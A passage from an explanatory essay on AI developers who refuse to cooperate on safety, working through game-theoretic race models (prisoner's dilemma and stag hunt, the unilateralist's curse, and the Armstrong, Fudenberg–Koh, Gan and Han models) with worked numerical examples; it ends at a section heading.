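# Whether AI developers can cooperate on safety when some of them refuse

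## The problem of the developer who will not cooperate

Companies and governments that build advanced AI can agree to take more care, by testing for longer, training more slowly and holding back systems they do not yet understand. Each gives up some speed, money or performance, a loss called the safety cost or safety tax. The agreement gives only partial protection if a developer outside it builds the dangerous system anyway. In October 2017 GoodAI, a Prague AI company, held a workshop in Tokyo on how to keep AI development from becoming a careless race. In their write-up of the meeting, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership listed among the open questions what to do about actors who do not see why cooperation matters or who refuse it, and asked, "How can we guarantee a safe future if there are unknown non-cooperators?"

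GoodAI had encountered a version of this problem at a smaller workshop in Prague that May. In *Avoiding the Precipice*, their account of the workshop, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) call for an incentive robust enough to push "even unknown actors" towards AI that is beneficial, or at least controllable. Participants found no such incentive at either meeting, and GoodAI planned to put the problem to the public in a prize competition.

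This was a question about the future in 2017, but it became practical in September 2026, when the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. These laboratories are frontier developers, meaning companies or state projects that build AI at or near the most capable level of the day. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of them could in theory slow down alone, but competition and the pursuit of profit stand in the way, so the proposals depend on the others slowing down too. Within days, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said instead that each company should see to the safety of its own technology, according to ABC News in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). That made Meta a holdout, meaning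 a developer known to the others that declines to join.

### Four kinds of non-cooperator

Developers stay out, or break ranks, for different reasons, and a remedy that works on one may do nothing to another.

Some doubt the danger, or doubt that it calls for joint action. Mark Zuckerberg's reasons are that customers will not want AI agents that work against them and that laboratories face heavy liability if their models cause harm (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026). He added that Meta had held back its own agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same. So a developer that refuses to cooperate is not necessarily careless. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide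 slowdown*, 2026), though he accepts that a company should pause if it thinks its own operations are getting out of control.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives an older reply to the argument from markets and liability. It points out that buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex AI system is, that much of the harm may fall on people who bought nothing, and that liability loses its force once the damage exceeds what a company could pay. Markets and liability are therefore weakest against the catastrophic harms that a slowdown is supposed to prevent. Still, a developer who doubts the danger mainly needs evidence, and may need little else once convinced.

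Evidence of danger may not sway a rival that already sees the danger and still wants to win. It can even make matters worse, because an AI powerful enough to be dangerous is also powerful enough to be worth racing for. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent writer on the race, argued in 2024 that if Washington and Beijing ever took the safety risk seriously, they would by then also understand that economic and military predominance was at stake. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists influence over standards, new markets, strategic leverage and military advantage among the things the winner might gain. To get such a rival to cooperate, the others have to change its incentives to race. The Tokyo participants had this in mind when they suggested that it must be "okay to come second".

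A cheat signs the agreement and secretly breaks it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms whose internal progress stays hidden until deployment. They found that a longer detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery, makes cheating more attractive because the cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Inspection is the obvious remedy, but it needs clear rules. Askell and colleagues warned that a company may fall short unintentionally, or that its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has.

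The remaining case is the hidden developer, whose existence or progress the others do not know about. They cannot persuade, pay, threaten or inspect a developer they have not found. How serious this problem is depends on what it takes to build advanced AI. The Tokyo list included both the assumption that general AI will need a large, well-funded project with heavy infrastructure and the assumption that a few key insights will be critical and could come from a small group. If the first assumption is right, hiding is hard. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), think a secret national project to build superintelligence would probably be discovered through its energy use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. That reasoning applies much less to a small group with a cheap method.

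### Two games

Game theorists describe such situations with payoffs, numbers that rank how good each outcome is for each party. In the tables below, two developers, A and B, each choose to work safely or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B works safely | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A works safely | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

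If A works safely, B gets 10 by doing the same and 12 by racing. If A races, B gets 0 by working safely and 1 by racing. B therefore races whatever A does, and A reasons in the same way. They end up with 1 each, although both could have had 10. This is the only equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. The 12 also illustrates free-riding, since B benefits from A's caution and takes the lead without bearing any of the burden of safety itself.

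Stag hunt:

| | B works safely | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A works safely | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only payoff that changes is the one for racing past a careful rival, which falls from 12 to 2, perhaps because an unsafe system would endanger its builder too. The numbers come from Katzke and Futerman, who call this game a trust dilemma, though it is usually called a stag hunt. B now does best by doing what it expects A to do, since working safely brings 10 rather than 2 if A works safely, and racing brings 1 rather than 0 if A races. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both developers work safely and a worse one in which both race. If B refuses to cooperate, it does so only because it lacks assurance that A will work safely.

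A developer's refusal to cooperate looks the same from outside in a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, talks, inspections and public pledges can end the refusal. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that A will cooperate does not change B's incentive to race, so someone has to reduce B's payoff for racing from 12 to below the 10 it would get by cooperating.

### Which game is the AI race?

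The case for racing usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this assumption central to that case and reject it, arguing that racing increases several catastrophic risks and makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power. They argue that if these dangers are more than negligible, each state would prefer not to build superintelligence as long as the other does not.

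A 2026 forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes the dispute precise enough to see what it turns on. Suppose winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing to such an AI costs W. If the winner loses control, everybody suffers a loss of D, and the chance of that is q. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds while the other holds back can expect

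(1 − q) × W − q × D

and it will prefer the joint pause when this is below zero, which happens when q is greater than W / (W + D). If losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good, the chance has to exceed 50% before the game becomes a stag hunt. If it is nine times as bad, 10% is the dividing line, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The harm from coming second drops out of the formula. A side that expects its rival to build, however, still does better by building too, at any q short of certainty, so a high risk makes the good equilibrium available without removing the bad one.

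The formula assumes that both sides hold the same beliefs, but each developer acts on its own estimate of q, and a developer with a low estimate may hold out. Suppose one side puts q at 20%, the other puts it at 2%, and D is nine times W. The worried side is in a stag hunt and wants assurance that the other will pause. The doubter is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race even against a partner it trusts completely. If the worried side knows this, it has reason to race as well, so one doubter is enough to prevent a pause between two parties.

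Willingness to cooperate also depends on who is ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can differ in capability. They find four possible situations, depending mainly on the perceived cost of losing control, the size of the lead and the winner's advantage. Both states may find it rational to pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but need assurance. In the fourth, which they call subversion, the leader pauses out of caution and the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake, which the leader's pause helps create.

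The two camps' models differ less than their titles do, and mostly over how large the danger is and whether the people in charge believe in it. Abraham and colleagues put "prisoner's dilemma" in their title, but they too find that countries speed up when the gains of being first exceed the perceived risks, and that cooperation is more stable when the perceived costs are higher. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that accumulating existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

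Both tables also describe a single decision, while real developers interact repeatedly. Askell and colleagues note that repetition helps because a developer that races now can expect retaliation later, which can give a repeated prisoner's dilemma payoffs similar to those of a stag hunt. Repetition helps less if AI advances so fast that a single lead decides the outcome, because there may be no later round in which to retaliate.

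### What makes cooperation likelier

For Askell and colleagues, a company cooperates when it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level; it can go on competing in everything else. Let p be the chance, in one developer's eyes, that its rival will cooperate. Call its payoffs a if both work safely, b if it works safely alone, c if it races past a careful rival, and d if both race. It should cooperate when

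p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

In the stag hunt above, this holds when p exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. If c rises from 2 to 9, the developer needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will cooperate. If c reaches 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no degree of confidence is enough.

Five factors that favour cooperation follow from this inequality. The table applies them to the middle case, where c is 9. The changes are illustrations, not estimates.

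| Factor | What it means for the developer deciding | Change in payoff | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | It has better reason to expect safe work from its rival | None; p itself rises | 50% |
| Shared upside | Safe work by both is worth more | a from 10 to 12 | 25% |
| Low exposure | Working safely alone hurts less | b from 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing past a careful rival gains less | c from 9 to 7 | 25% |
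| Shared downside | A race by both is worse | d from 1 to 0.5 | 33% |

A company that shows more trust, or withdraws it, tends to give its rival reason to do the same. Katzke and Futerman suggest a conditional commitment, a credible promise to cooperate if the other side does. Such a promise could work even in the prisoner's dilemma, because the rival would then be choosing between 10 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and could no longer get 12 by defecting alone. But the company making the promise must be able to see what its rival is doing and respond in time, and a rival that cheats tries to prevent this.

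Other industries have partly solved this problem. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a European Union rule that made electronics manufacturers switch to lead-free solder. A firm that kept using lead could not sell there, so its refusal did little harm to the compliant firms. A maker of USB connectors gains nothing by departing from the standard, because its plugs would not fit. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, American nuclear operators set up and paid for their own inspection body, knowing that one plant's failure could damage them all.

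The Tokyo workshop was looking for measures that work on firms nobody has heard of. The solder rule and the USB standard do, because those firms need customers. A developer that wants a powerful AI for its own use, or for a military, does not need customers.

One assumption here is that being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios.

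### Why numbers matter

Two-player tables hide a difficulty that grows with the size of the field. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some step that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good. Each judges independently whether the step would do good, and each judgement contains some random error. If the step is in fact harmful, the group takes it as soon as its most optimistic member makes a large enough mistake. With a chance p of such a mistake for each of N members, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

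1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 15 developers independently has a 5% chance of going ahead with a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. Persuading five of them to give up entirely would lower that to 40%, while halving the chance for all 15 would lower it to 32%. To get the total down to 10%, each developer's chance would have to be about 0.7%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Developers read the same research and watch one another, so their mistakes will overlap, which lowers the figure. On the other hand, the formula leaves out greed and rivalry, and one developer's decision to go ahead may lead others to follow, which it also omits. Bostrom and colleagues show that well-meaning developers who are unsure are enough to cause the problem; developers who want to win add to it.

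Bostrom and colleagues propose that each member of a group become less willing to act alone, whether by sharing information, by deferring to a vote or an institution, or by allowing for the chance that it is the most optimistic member. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February. A member can allow for its own optimism without contacting the others. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online reply, therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw in every kind of agent. In principle, even a hidden developer could correct itself this way if it were conscientious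 and aware of its situation, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the full calculation in practice. They also take seriously the objection that mavericks who ignored their peers have often done good.

The curse also works in reverse. When a plan needs everyone's consent, a single member can block it, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. An AI agreement that takes effect only when every developer has signed gives the most reluctant developer that power, while one that requires fewer signatures has to survive with some developers outside it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine four nations that agree to decide by majority vote whether to pursue a risky project, while a fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for denying the fifth a vote, partly to give it an incentive to accept the outcome, but that does not stop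 it from going ahead.

Developers and governments have tried or proposed many ways of dealing with that fifth party, from promises by a single company to threats between states. Each raises three questions: what does a holdout gain by staying out, how does the arrangement change that gain, and what happens if the holdout stays out anyway?

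## Two models of a race against a rival that never slows down

The simplest response to a developer that refuses to cooperate is to keep working safely without it. How much this achieves depends on how far the careful developer falls behind, and on whether the holdout can cause a disaster anyway. Two formal models help work this out. In one, teams run a single race and trade safety for a better chance of winning. In the other, firms earn profits over time and can speed up or slow down at any point. Both describe rivals that respond to incentives, so a rival that never slows down is a hard case for them.

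### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

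The number m measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. If m is 10, dropping every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the range in skill. If m is 1, the most skilled team taking every precaution ties with the least skilled team taking none.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

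Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them use the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/m. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it, so the cut brings a gain of s × e × x/m. The cut also adds x to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it costs x/n. The gain and the cost balance when

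s = m / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This shows why a crowded race is more dangerous. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so the flaws in its own design seldom matter to it, while the advantage from cutting a corner stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues solve two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows everyone's. The percentages below follow from their formulas but do not appear in the paper.

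| Teams | Range of skill (m) | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk falls as skill matters more and as enmity declines. It usually rises with the number of teams, but it can fall when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With m = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Armstrong and colleagues still think merging teams would usually help, along with sharing technology and building trust.

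Their most surprising result is that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, and that at high enmity it is most dangerous when everybody knows. A team that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. This would be a problem for anyone who hopes to manage rivals through openness.

This result depends on the extreme assumption that the higher score always wins, no matter how small the margin. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, add luck and vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Teams compete harder when they learn they are close and ease off when they learn they are far apart. If a lead only improves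 the odds, the second effect is stronger and openness makes the race safer.

Emery and colleagues think real technology races are of this noisier kind, because winning depends on many decisions and on chance. That seems right for most of AI's history, but it would no longer hold if a small lead could quickly become permanent. Inspectors can also check a rival's precautions without publishing its capabilities, and neither paper finds any danger in that.

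### A careful team against a reckless one

Every team in these equilibria adjusts its safety to what it expects from the others. The most stubborn holdout would set s = 0 permanently. Armstrong and colleagues do not treat that case. The calculations in the rest of this part use their rules but are not from their paper.

Take two teams, one careful and one that always sets s = 0. The careful team wins if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than s, which has a probability of (1 − s/m)²/2. The outcome is safe only if the careful team wins and its AI then works:

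chance of a safe outcome = s × (1 − s/m)² / 2

This is highest at s = m/3, or at s = 1 once m reaches 3.

| Range of skill (m) | Safe outcome at full safety | Best level of safety | Safe outcome at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1/3 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 2/3 | 14.8% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 1 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 40.5% | 1 | 40.5% |

At m = 1, a completely safe team never wins. It does better to give up two thirds of its safety, which gives a 7% chance of a good outcome. At m = 3, full safety is the best policy and gives a 22% chance. However large m becomes, the chance stays below 50%, because the reckless team is more capable half the time. A careful team can exceed 50% only with a head start. If its capability is more than 1 above its rival's, it can be completely safe and still win.

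Enmity makes no difference here because a victory for the reckless team always ends in disaster, which the careful team values at 0 however it feels about its rival. A selfish team and a public-spirited one would therefore choose the same level of safety.

A team that wins with s = 0 gets nothing, but a team that doubts the danger may still choose it. Suppose a team believes that an AI built without precautions fails only one time in five, and that this risk falls in proportion as precautions increase. Suppose also that m = 3, e = 1, and its rival works in complete safety. By dropping all precautions, the doubter wins 78% of the time and expects to win safely in 62% of races. If it matched its rival's care, it would expect to do so in only 50%, and by its own estimate no intermediate level of safety does better than none. The careful team's best reply is to stay completely safe, so the two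 teams are in equilibrium. If the careful team is right about the danger, the outcome is safe only 22% of the time.

Adding a team can raise or lower the chance of a safe outcome, depending on whether that team is careful or reckless. If a second reckless team enters the race at m = 3, the careful team should lower its safety to 3/4, and the best achievable chance of a safe outcome falls to about 11%. If a second completely safe team enters instead, the chance rises to about 35%, because the reckless team now has to beat two rivals. So recruiting careful developers helps even when the holdout refuses to join them.

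All these figures are based on the assumption that the race ends when somebody wins. Emery and colleagues drop this assumption and let overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions. They find that the race becomes more dangerous the more those precautions matter, because losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners and because each team is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. The 22% figure is therefore too optimistic unless a careful winner can stop the reckless team from finishing its own system.

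### Racing ahead of safety research

Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets developers change speed as they go, as real developers can. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and their capabilities grow accordingly. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1.

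There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that depends only on how far that firm is beyond the threshold, not on the other firm's position. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. In this model, pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

A firm's profit grows at rate a (the paper's alpha) with its own capability and shrinks at rate b (the paper's beta) with its rival's, where a is larger than b. The firm discounts future profits at rate r. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing from the threshold with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a permanent race worth as much as it is under the real, changing hazard.

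Two comparisons explain their results. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains 1 − g in speed, and profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b). The firms are better off pacing together if the effective hazard exceeds this amount. If the rival will race in any case, its progress hurts the firm equally whether the firm races or paces, so b drops out. The firm is then better off pacing only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)a, the extra growth in its own profit from racing, which is a higher threshold.

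| Effective hazard | With a = 2, b = 1, g = 1/2 | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with r = 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. If two level firms pace forever, each gets 1/(r − g(a − b)), or 0.400 for every unit of current profit. If they race forever, each gets 1/(r − (a − b) + 0.9), or 0.345, so both prefer pacing. Suppose instead that one firm is ahead by 0.1 and its rival never slows down. The leader gets 0.340 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, but 0.345 if it races at once, so it races. This is again a stag hunt, in which slowing down alone lowers the leader's payoff by about 0.005.

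The cutoffs are (1 − g)b apart, so the range in which a firm will pace only if its rival does too is wide when the rival's progress harms the firm a lot. Faster progress in safety research lowers both cutoffs. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.50 to just above 0.55 would rule out a permanent race between rational firms. Funding safety research doesn't require the holdout's consent, so it is one of the few changes in the model that a careful developer can make alone. Timing also matters, because a leading firm that is already far above the threshold would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

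Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival always races. At a constant hazard of 1.5, the leader in the example would get 0.307 by pacing until its rival caught up, against 0.286 by racing at once. But the benefit lasts only as long as the lead. The rival gains half a unit of capability per unit of time, so it closes a gap of 0.1 in 0.2 time units. From then on, the rival alone sets the level of danger. Slowing down lowers the chance of a disaster within one time unit from 78% to 70%, but if the rival never slows down, disaster comes eventually in either case.

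Roussel and colleagues' model of two states has a similar pair of thresholds. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if losing control would be bad enough, but losing control must be worse still before the state will pause while its rival races. In the model, a winner that races has a 15% chance of losing control. In a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about the technology, two states that are level will pause together if losing control is at least 0.8 times as bad as winning is good, and either will pause alone at 2.2 times. A leader that would win 80% of the time if both paused will pause alone at 0.3 times, while the state behind it will do so only at 4.1 times.

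In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state may be willing to pause alone because it can still win. When the two states are level, the one that pauses wins about a third of the time. If pausing meant certain defeat, the size of the disaster would not affect the state's decision, because the rival would build the system either way and disaster would be just as likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this result for a race in which the winner takes almost everything. In that race, a worse catastrophe does not change whether a player deploys, and only widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss. The case for slowing down alone therefore depends more on whether it makes disaster less likely than on how bad the disaster would be.

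### How long a cheat can stay unseen

Between the two cutoffs, pacing depends on each firm's commitment to race if the other stops pacing. To find out how slow detection can be before pacing fails, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to earn money only after a lag L.

A cheat can then race for L units of time while its rival still paces. By the time the rival responds, the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps. Let B(L) be the value of cheating in this way. With a constant hazard h, Fudenberg and Koh's expression for it simplifies to

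B(L) = 1/u − (1/u − 1/v) × e^(−uL)

where u = r − a + bg + h, v = r − a + b + h, and e is now the base of natural logarithms instead of enmity. With the values above and h = 0.9, u is 2.4 and v is 2.9.

Pacing is worth 0.400. If the rival notices cheating at once, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as a joint race and 0.055 less than pacing. If the rival never notices, cheating is worth 0.417, which is 0.017 more than pacing. Cheating and pacing are worth the same, with B(L) equal to 0.400, when the lag is about 0.61 time units. Fudenberg and Koh prove that such a limit exists; the figure of 0.61 and those in the next table come from applying their formula.

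| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The time unit is arbitrary, so these are not months or years. The important result is how steeply the limit rises with the hazard. Firms that consider the technology very dangerous can tolerate slow inspection, while firms that think it only just dangerous enough to be worth pacing need to see each other's progress almost immediately. Below the lower cutoff, no inspection is fast enough, because a firm would race even in full view of its rival.

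Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by placing outside evaluators inside the firms, and give METR, which tests advanced AI systems, as an example. This helps with a firm that has signed an agreement and might cheat. But a hidden developer's lag lasts until somebody finds the developer, and in the example above such a developer would do better by racing.

### A rival that thinks the risk is small

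Both firms in this model agree on the hazard. If the first firm instead put it at 0.9 and the second at 0.4, with everything else unchanged, the second would expect 0.417 from racing if both raced, and more if the first slowed down. Pacing would bring it only 0.400, so neither trust in the first firm nor the threat that it would race in return would stop the second from racing.

The worried firm now faces a rival that always races. If it has a small lead, it compares 0.340 with 0.345 and races too, although it believes that both firms are making a mistake. A firm that estimated the hazard to be above 1 would slow down while it was ahead, until the doubter overtook it.

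Pacing becomes possible once the doubter's estimate passes 0.5, so persuasion does not have to raise it to 0.9. But the agreement then has to suit the less worried party. If the doubter comes to believe in a hazard of 0.6, it will cheat whenever the lag is longer than about 0.09, while its partner would keep to the bargain at lags up to 0.61, so a half-convinced party needs much closer inspection than a convinced one. These calculations hold beliefs fixed. Roussel and colleagues leave the effect of differing beliefs to future work, and experiments would have to test whether real people reason this way.

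A developer may also be unsure whether its rival is a doubter. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model this uncertainty with a rival that may be a "crazy type" and never stop. Two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The danger ends only when both have stopped. Each firm learns that the other has stopped after a random delay.

The outcome depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are rational. At intermediate trust, rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment, but they can also get stuck in a permanent race because neither is willing to stop first. At high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and a permanent race between two rational firms becomes unlikely.

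With the values that Fudenberg and Koh use in their figures and an average delay of two time units, the low zone ends at about a 9% chance that the rival is rational, and the high zone begins at about 17%. At a 50% chance, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4%, so fear of a fanatical rival need not prevent rational firms from cooperating. But these thresholds come from values that make a joint stop worth more than eight times as much as a permanent race, and the thresholds would rise if that advantage shrank. High trust does not protect against a rival that really never stops, since the danger continues for as long as that rival keeps going.

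Faster detection can make matters worse in this model. When a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it is tempted to keep racing until it does, and if both firms do this, neither stops. Suppose each firm puts the chance that the other is rational at about 8%. An agreed stop can hold if detection takes three time units on average, but not if it takes one. A firm gains by stopping first only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a shorter delay only helps. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's model includes uncertainty about the rival's type and makes a stop final, which harms a firm that stops when its rival does not. An agreement that lets firms resume work if others fail to stop would reduce that harm, though Fudenberg and Koh have not yet worked out how reversible stops would change their results.

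### More than two developers

Fudenberg and Koh's argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if every firm can see immediately when another stops. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it and stop in turn, down to the last firm, which also prefers to stop. The argument no longer holds if one firm will not stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms, but its assumption about danger carries over to a larger field. If the hazard depends only on the most advanced developer, then once a racing firm takes the lead, the danger is no less with nine other firms pacing than with one. The nine can delay this by starting well ahead, but being in the majority does not let them prevent it.

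Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that every laboratory adds its own share of the danger. Each one decides what part of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. More research brings it to very advanced AI sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all of them. Gan asks how large a cut in the overall hazard would make a laboratory accept one more month of delay. With N laboratories the answer is

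N × r + k × (N − 1) × w

where r is the monthly discount rate, k measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and w is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A laboratory bears only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds, which multiplies the discount rate by N, and every additional rival is one more competitor from which it can take the prize. In Gan's scenario the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two laboratories, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. A common rule that bound them all would accept the delay for a cut of only 0.25% a month.

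The scenario assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe when three laboratories race. A common rule that nearly halts capability research lowers the risk to about 6%. If only one laboratory adopts the same near-total halt, the risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one under the common rule. Most of this drop comes from the laboratory's own restraint. If its rivals did not react, the risk would be about 61% by Gan's formula for the combined hazard. The remaining four points come from the rivals cutting the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%.

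Those percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, competing laboratories still go faster than they would jointly choose, but a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The more durable finding is that one developer's restraint helps much more when each developer's systems are a separate source of danger than when the danger comes only from whoever is furthest ahead. Accidents with systems of roughly equal power would fit Gan's assumption better, and a first loss of control over a system more powerful than all the others would fit Fudenberg and Koh's.

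Rivals may respond to restraint by speeding up. Gan finds that when one laboratory in an evenly matched race slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each laboratory keeps whether it wins or not, where N is the number of laboratories. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. This threshold is 3 for three laboratories, 8 for four and 15 for five, so modest restraint is more likely to make the others speed up when more laboratories are racing.

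Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about crowded races with a different model. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Some of the policies that can help, such as consolidating firms or regulating their resources, change the competition a holdout faces and don't require it to change its mind about the danger.

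## Experiments and simulations of rewards, penalties and pledges

Careful developers can change the competition that a holdout faces by helping one another, by slowing the holdout down, or by signing a pledge with penalties for breaking it. Since 2019 The Anh Han of Teesside University and several co-authors have compared these measures in a family of race models. Firms in these models copy whatever has worked for others, whereas those in the work of Armstrong and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh calculate their best move in advance. In 2026 Han and other co-authors published results from people and language models playing a version of the same race.

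### Firms that copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which firms choose each round to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves a firm forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1. The firms share the round's benefit b in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. With probability p, customers learn that a firm has worked unsafely and refuse its product, so it earns nothing that round. An unsafe firm may also suffer a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. The chance of this is q if the firm never works safely, and proportionally lower if it sometimes does.

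A firm can follow one of three strategies: always work safely, never work safely, or reciprocate, which means starting safely and then copying the rival's last move. In the simulations, 100 firms meet in pairs. Each firm compares its earnings with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to switch to the other's strategy. Occasionally a firm tries a strategy at random.

An example with five firms shows what a holdout gains in one round. If k of N firms work safely, an unsafe firm expects

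(1 − p) × s × b / (k + s × (N − k))

Suppose the benefit is 10, safety costs each firm 1, and a firm that skips safety works twice as fast. If all five firms work safely, each gets a fifth of the benefit and is left with 1 after the cost of safety. If one refuses, it gets a third of the benefit and has no safety cost, so its expected payoff is 3.33 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that it is exposed and gets nothing. Refusing is therefore more profitable than working safely unless p is at least 70%. If a disaster would also wipe out the refusing firm's earnings half the time, that threshold falls to 40%.

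The first refusal is the hardest to prevent. Careful firms gain customers when a holdout is exposed, so each refusal gives the remaining firms more reason to stay careful. By the same formulas, once one firm has left, a 59% chance of exposure keeps the second from following. If four have left, 17% is enough to keep the fifth, which would have the whole market to itself if customers found out about the others. Both figures depend on Han and colleagues' simplifying assumption that customers find out about all the unsafe firms at once or about none.

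### When reciprocity is enough

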